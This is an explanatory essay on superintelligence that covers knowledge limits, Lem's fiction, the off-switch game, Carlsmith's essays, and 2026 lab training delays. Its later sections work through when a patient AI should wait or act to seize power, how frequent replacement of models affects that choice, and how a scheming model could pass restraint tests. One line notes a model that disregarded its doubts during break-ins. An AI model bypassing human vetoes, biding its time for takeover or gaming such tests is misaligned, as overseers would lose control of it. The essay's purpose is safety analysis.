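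Nurses are the most likely to notice when a care robot fails. bianet describes care robots being sold to nursing homes while nurses are losing their jobs. If a home replaces its nurses, a resident who can't speak clearly may have nobody left who can tell that the robot has misunderstood her.

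## What changes if superintelligence is imagined as fallible or patient?

Bostrom defines superintelligence only by comparison with people, so a superintelligence could still make mistakes, and there is plenty it might not know. Yet hopeful and fearful writers alike often imagine it with godlike foresight. Some critics have tried imagining it without that foresight, and others have asked whether the machine, or the people building it, could be more patient.

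### What no intellect could know

Some limits come from mathematics. Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. His proof covers any machine that follows a procedure, however fast it runs.

Other limits come from missing information. If a spy scrambles a message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once, the result fits every possible message of that length equally well. A superintelligence couldn't recover the message by thinking harder, though it might get it another way, such as by bribing the spy. Weather forecasting has a related problem. Even a cleverer forecaster would need more measurements, because tiny errors in today's data grow until, after about two weeks, a forecast is little better than the seasonal average.

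These limits weaken takeover stories in which the machine foresees every countermeasure and wins in one faultless move, but they do little to reduce the general worry. Sailors and the animals they brought wiped out the dodo within about a century, even though the sailors' foresight was limited too. A powerful but fallible machine could also cause a disaster by accident, which an omniscient one would not.

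### Lem's ocean

*Re-Envisioning Superintelligence using Generative AI and Science Fiction* (2025), a conference paper from Cambridge, rejects visions of superintelligence as an all-powerful machine or as the cause of an apocalypse. It describes a superintelligence that develops alongside humanity through "collective symbiosis, ethical autonomy, and creative play". The paper draws on five works of fiction, two of them by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem.

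In Lem's *Solaris* (1961), scientists study a planet-wide ocean that seems to think. The ocean constantly transforms itself but has no interest in building cities or conquering space. *Exbodiment* (2024), a paper on mind and matter, quotes a passage describing how newspapers mistakenly encouraged people to see it as a "cosmic yogi", an all-knowing sage that had grasped the vanity of action and fallen silent.

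The passage is a warning to critics as well as to the people they criticise. Lem's public avoided imagining the ocean as a conqueror, but the wise old man they imagined instead was also a human type. Someone who replaces the ruling superintelligence with a mother, a bodhisattva or a playful companion may be making the same mistake.

Not all the other novels support symbiosis and play. In Jack Williamson's *The Humanoids*, robots built to keep people from harm stop them from doing anything risky, which the paper could use as a case against paternalism. But the superintelligence in Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* is a ruler. It has scattered most of humanity across other planets and forbids time travel on pain of destruction.

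The method adds little evidence. Banerjee (2025) published the project's code as *science_fiction_LLM*. The code gives a language model a set of documents and asks it to reimagine superintelligence, in one case repeatedly. A language model will produce a new vision when asked for one, and asking repeatedly doesn't test that vision. The paper also offers its vision in place of "rigid safety constraints". Safety researchers would like to build a machine that develops happily alongside people, but describing one doesn't remove the need for constraints on a machine that turns out differently.

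In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan objects to any argument of this kind. She traces the AI industry's talk of existential risk to people who read fiction literally, and thinks the fear distracts them from the industry's environmental and social damage. Her complaint should apply equally to hopeful novels, but it doesn't prove that the risk is unreal, because a fear that comes from fiction can still be justified.

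According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research sees superintelligence as a collective system that people belong to, rather than a separate machine, and holds that it has existed for thousands of years. Such a collective is plainly fallible. Bostrom had already considered collectives, but he counted one as superintelligent only if it vastly outperformed every thinking system that exists today, including today's collectives. Weyl's use of the word draws attention to how people and machines work together, but it leaves no name for the kind of system that worries Bostrom.

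### A machine that asks first

In Lem's story "Trurl's Machine", an inventor builds a thinking machine eight storeys high that insists two and two make seven. When he won't agree, it chases him across the country. The machine is dangerous because it is wrong and certain. Researchers at Berkeley have worked out mathematically how some doubt would change a machine's behaviour.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off.

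Suppose the robot thinks an act has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human knows which case it is, she allows the good act and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

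If the human judges wrongly one time in five, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 and is still the best option. It remains so until she is wrong three times in seven, or about 43 per cent of the time.

The result changes as the robot becomes more confident that the act is good:

| Robot's probability that the act is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs one time in five |
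|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.85 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With the imperfect judge, the robot gains by bypassing her once its confidence passes about 0.89. With a perfect judge, deferring never does worse, but a robot that is certain gains nothing from it, since it already knows her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a robot that is certain will defer only if the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the game to a robot that has to estimate people's preferences from what they tell it. It also finds that, if the human is fallible, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, so developers shouldn't use learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

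This robot defers because it expects the human to know something it doesn't, not because it is obedient, and it would stop deferring if it thought her a poor judge. I. J. Good wanted his machine to be "docile", and Hinton says technology bosses want a submissive assistant. The robot in the game is more like a surgeon who asks a patient about her wishes before operating.

It also follows that the robot will sometimes be right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't show the toddler a big red off switch. A superintelligence might see most adults as toddlers. Its uncertainty would also shrink as it learned more about what people want, so both reasons for deferring would weaken over time.

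Gaps in a superintelligence's knowledge of the world could slow this down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knows someone's preferences perfectly might lack a fact that she has, and so do something she knows to be disastrous. For example, a nurse may know that a resident nods when he means no. A superintelligence that recognised how much of this local knowledge it lacked would have a lasting reason to ask.

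Developers can't make a machine as doubtful as possible, because it would be useless. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra doubt did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. The game also leaves out other sources of information. If the robot could learn the answer elsewhere, it might disable its off switch, find out, and then decide.

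The biggest limitation is the assumption that the robot already wants what the human wants. A machine that wants to collect stamps but is unsure how has no reason to value the human's veto. Uncertainty helps only if the machine is already roughly aligned and acts on its doubts. Mythos 5 explained its doubts away during its break-ins.

### Gentleness and green

The off-switch game shows why a machine might hold back. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the first essay in a series on otherness and control, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks how people should hold back too. He is also worried about AI, and his shortest argument for the danger is that advanced AI would be like a second, more powerful species on Earth, which is scary.

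Carlsmith likes a documentary in which a diver befriends an octopus by approaching it very gently, but the diver was much stronger than the octopus. In a 2024 lecture on his essay series, he contrasts this with the story of Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who tried to be gentle with grizzly bears until one ate him alive. Carlsmith thinks an AI could deserve respect and still kill people as a bear would.

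Carlsmith mainly criticizes a line of thought he finds in Yudkowsky. On this view, you can't trust nature because it is indifferent to people, you can't trust intelligence because smarter minds don't come to share the same values, and you can't trust competition because it rewards power rather than goodness. You can trust only agents who share your values, and you share them best, so you should get control of the future yourself.

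A superintelligent AI could follow the same reasoning. In Carlsmith's words, "you can end up lobbing insults at the AI that apply to yourself". Feminist critics of control make the same complaint about mastery, but Carlsmith makes it without any claim about men. He also warns against deciding that AI risk is unreal because people could use it to justify frightening behaviour, which is the error those critics are most tempted to make. His recommendation is fairly ordinary, since people already live with others whose values they don't share by relying on property, tolerance and limits on power. For example, most of us don't take over a neighbour's garden because we think he is wasting it.

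In *On green*, Carlsmith adds a less ordinary attitude, named after a colour in the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. In his version of the game's scheme, white stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power, red for passion, and green for nature, tradition and humility. His example of green is Ogion, a wizard in Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who once calmed an earthquake but lets the rain fall on him when other wizards would send it away. A green person respects things without needing to approve of them, and takes some joy in meeting what they don't control. Carlsmith applies this even to an ancient alien superintelligence, before which humans would be like children. He wants those children to be respectful but to keep their own judgement and grow up, unlike the babies in Hinton's analogy.

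Carlsmith admits that he can't define this respect precisely and that it may not survive scrutiny. He sees research on AI that makes few changes to the world, or accepts correction, as an attempt to build a little green into a machine. The off-switch game is an example of this research. Yudkowsky has largely given up on such work because he thinks holding back is unnatural for any agent clever enough to do difficult things.

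### Yin and yang

Carlsmith also uses the Chinese terms yang, for doing and controlling, and yin, for receiving and letting go. He told his audience that he was ignoring some of the words' traditional connotations, the most important of which is gender.

Yin and yang first meant the shady and sunny sides of a hill. By the Han dynasty (206 BCE to 220 CE), scholars had associated yin with women and yang with men, and ranked them. Dong Zhongshu placed ruler over subject, father over son and husband over wife, as yang over yin. Around 100 CE the historian Ban Zhao, a woman, taught her daughters that yang is rigid and yin yields, so men should be strong and women gentle. The *Daodejing*, the best-known Daoist text, had already reversed the ranking, advising readers to know the male but keep to the female.

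In the older scheme, yin and yang described a person's position and not a fixed nature, so the same official was yang to his wife and yin to his emperor. A writer can therefore ask for "more yin" without making an essentialist request for more of what women supposedly are, though it may seem that way. Le Guin's novel also complicates the link between yin and women, since its patient wizards are all men and its villagers have a saying about how weak women's magic is. She returned to the problem in *Tehanu* (1990), whose heroine is a middle-aged widow looking after a burned child.

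### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that once humanity has made itself safe from extinction, it should spend a long time working out what to do with the future before doing anything irreversible. He and fellow philosopher William MacAskill call this period the long reflection. It might last for centuries, which is short compared with the time humanity could have left.

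The reasoning resembles the off-switch game. People who are unsure what is worth doing should keep their options open while they find out. But Carlsmith doubts that thinking harder would bring everyone to the same values, because people start from different intuitions. If he is right, reflection might end in clearer disagreement.

The economist Robin Hanson has objected that stopping everyone who didn't want to wait would take something like a world government. That authority could easily decide that the reflection should never end. Patience on this scale requires Bostrom's singleton, so even this gentle proposal may depend on a degree of control that Carlsmith distrusts. A shorter, voluntary delay avoids this problem, but anyone can ignore it.

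### Six weeks

In 2026, AI company leaders began asking for such a delay. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development because AI systems might soon design their own successors. It would support a pause only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026).

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats the essay as the start of a new phase of the debate. Altman agreed with Amodei's essay, and OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models that month.

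On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He also wants a law under which, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.

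OpenAI's proposal, published the same day by Altman and Greg Brockman, has more to do with how people imagine superintelligence. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers could raise these limits as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman's warning that systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond our control. Altman and Brockman treat superintelligence as a matter of degree, unlike the usual story in which it arrives all at once and takes over.

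They suggest measuring perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of eight means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. Predicting text isn't the same as outwitting people, and developers can reward success to make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions. OpenAI also proposes using other tests, and a limit would depend heavily on them.

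Anthropic's delay is short given how fast its models are improving. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. Smaller experiments also continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, and more than a hundred other employees are to follow.

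The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a more basic complaint, that nobody outside Anthropic can see the delay. The company alone knows the original date and decides when it is ready. Before its shares went on sale, it told investors about a delay of more than a month and listed it among the risks. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day. Amodei's proposed law would partly answer this complaint by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Until then, outsiders have no good way to tell whether a company is holding back or would have waited regardless.

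### Restrained, or biding its time

The same difficulty arises with machines, where it matters more. Suppose an agent can try for its goal now, with a 0.3 probability of success, or wait ten steps and have a 0.9 probability. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it places on a success one step later as a fraction of the value of a success now. A patient agent has a δ close to 1.

Waiting is better if 0.9 × δ¹⁰ exceeds 0.3, so δ must be above about 0.90. An agent with δ = 0.95 values waiting at 0.54 and waits, while one with δ = 0.85 values it at 0.18 and acts at once.

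The calculation is the same whether the agent's goal is to cure malaria or overthrow a government, and a patient agent with either goal would look equally restrained for ten steps. If the goal is a takeover, patience triples the chance of success. An impatient machine would fail seven times in ten, and the survivors would have had a warning. So patience makes an agent better at achieving its goal, whether that goal is good or bad.

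A superintelligence might well be patient, since it needn't grow old, but its makers could still give it reasons to hurry. If it had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding against them after waiting ten steps, but a 12 per cent chance at each step of being replaced by a newer model, its overall chance of success by waiting would be 0.9 × 0.88¹⁰, or about 25 per cent. With no other reason to discount the future, it would do better to act now if its present chance were higher than that. Replacing models often might therefore bring a hostile one into the open while its chances were poor. It might also provoke a reckless attempt, which is only an advantage if people can survive it.

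An agent shows restraint when it holds back despite having nothing to gain by waiting. A tester could offer the machine what looks like a 90% chance of seizing power and see whether it declines. But a clever machine may suspect a test, and a scheming one would then decline too. Researchers would need to examine how the machine reached its decision, which they can currently do only in part.

### The case against delay

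In 1996 the young Yudkowsky, who then wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, wrote that he had had enough of 150,000 people dying every day. In his later story "The Sword of the Good", which Carlsmith retells, the Lord of Dark says that wizards talk about "equilibrium" only when they don't want to bother helping anyone. Carlsmith thinks the charge is partly fair, since smallpox was natural and people were right to get rid of it. But he also points out that the Lord of Dark seeks unlimited power, that nobody could hold him to account, and that the hero kills a man on his orders without asking why.

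About 150,000 people die each day, or 55 million a year, which is roughly two-thirds of one per cent of everyone alive. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and that a failure would kill everybody. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would then be worth it if it cut the chance of failure by more than two-thirds of a percentage point. The threshold is lower if superintelligence would prevent only some deaths, and lower still if future generations count too. A woman with terminal cancer is seldom among the people who decide how long to wait, and she could reasonably reject this calculation because the delay might take away her only chance of survival.

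Waiting also has to improve the odds enough to justify the delay. In the example above, it raised the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9. If the chance rose only to 0.35, the agent should wait only if δ exceeded about 0.985. Similarly, for the people building superintelligence, a pause in which nobody solves anything would have almost no benefit to offset its downsides. It could even make things worse if chips and methods kept improving while companies held off large training runs, because the first model after the pause might be a bigger leap than anyone was ready for.

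Some critics think the reason for delay is mistaken. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If that criticism is right, delay would protect against something that was never going to happen. But the case for delay requires only a machine that people can't correct in time, not an all-powerful one.

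The remaining concern is competition from rivals. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay fits within that lead over China, but a pause of several years would need China's agreement and a way to check that it complied. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex process of arms control.
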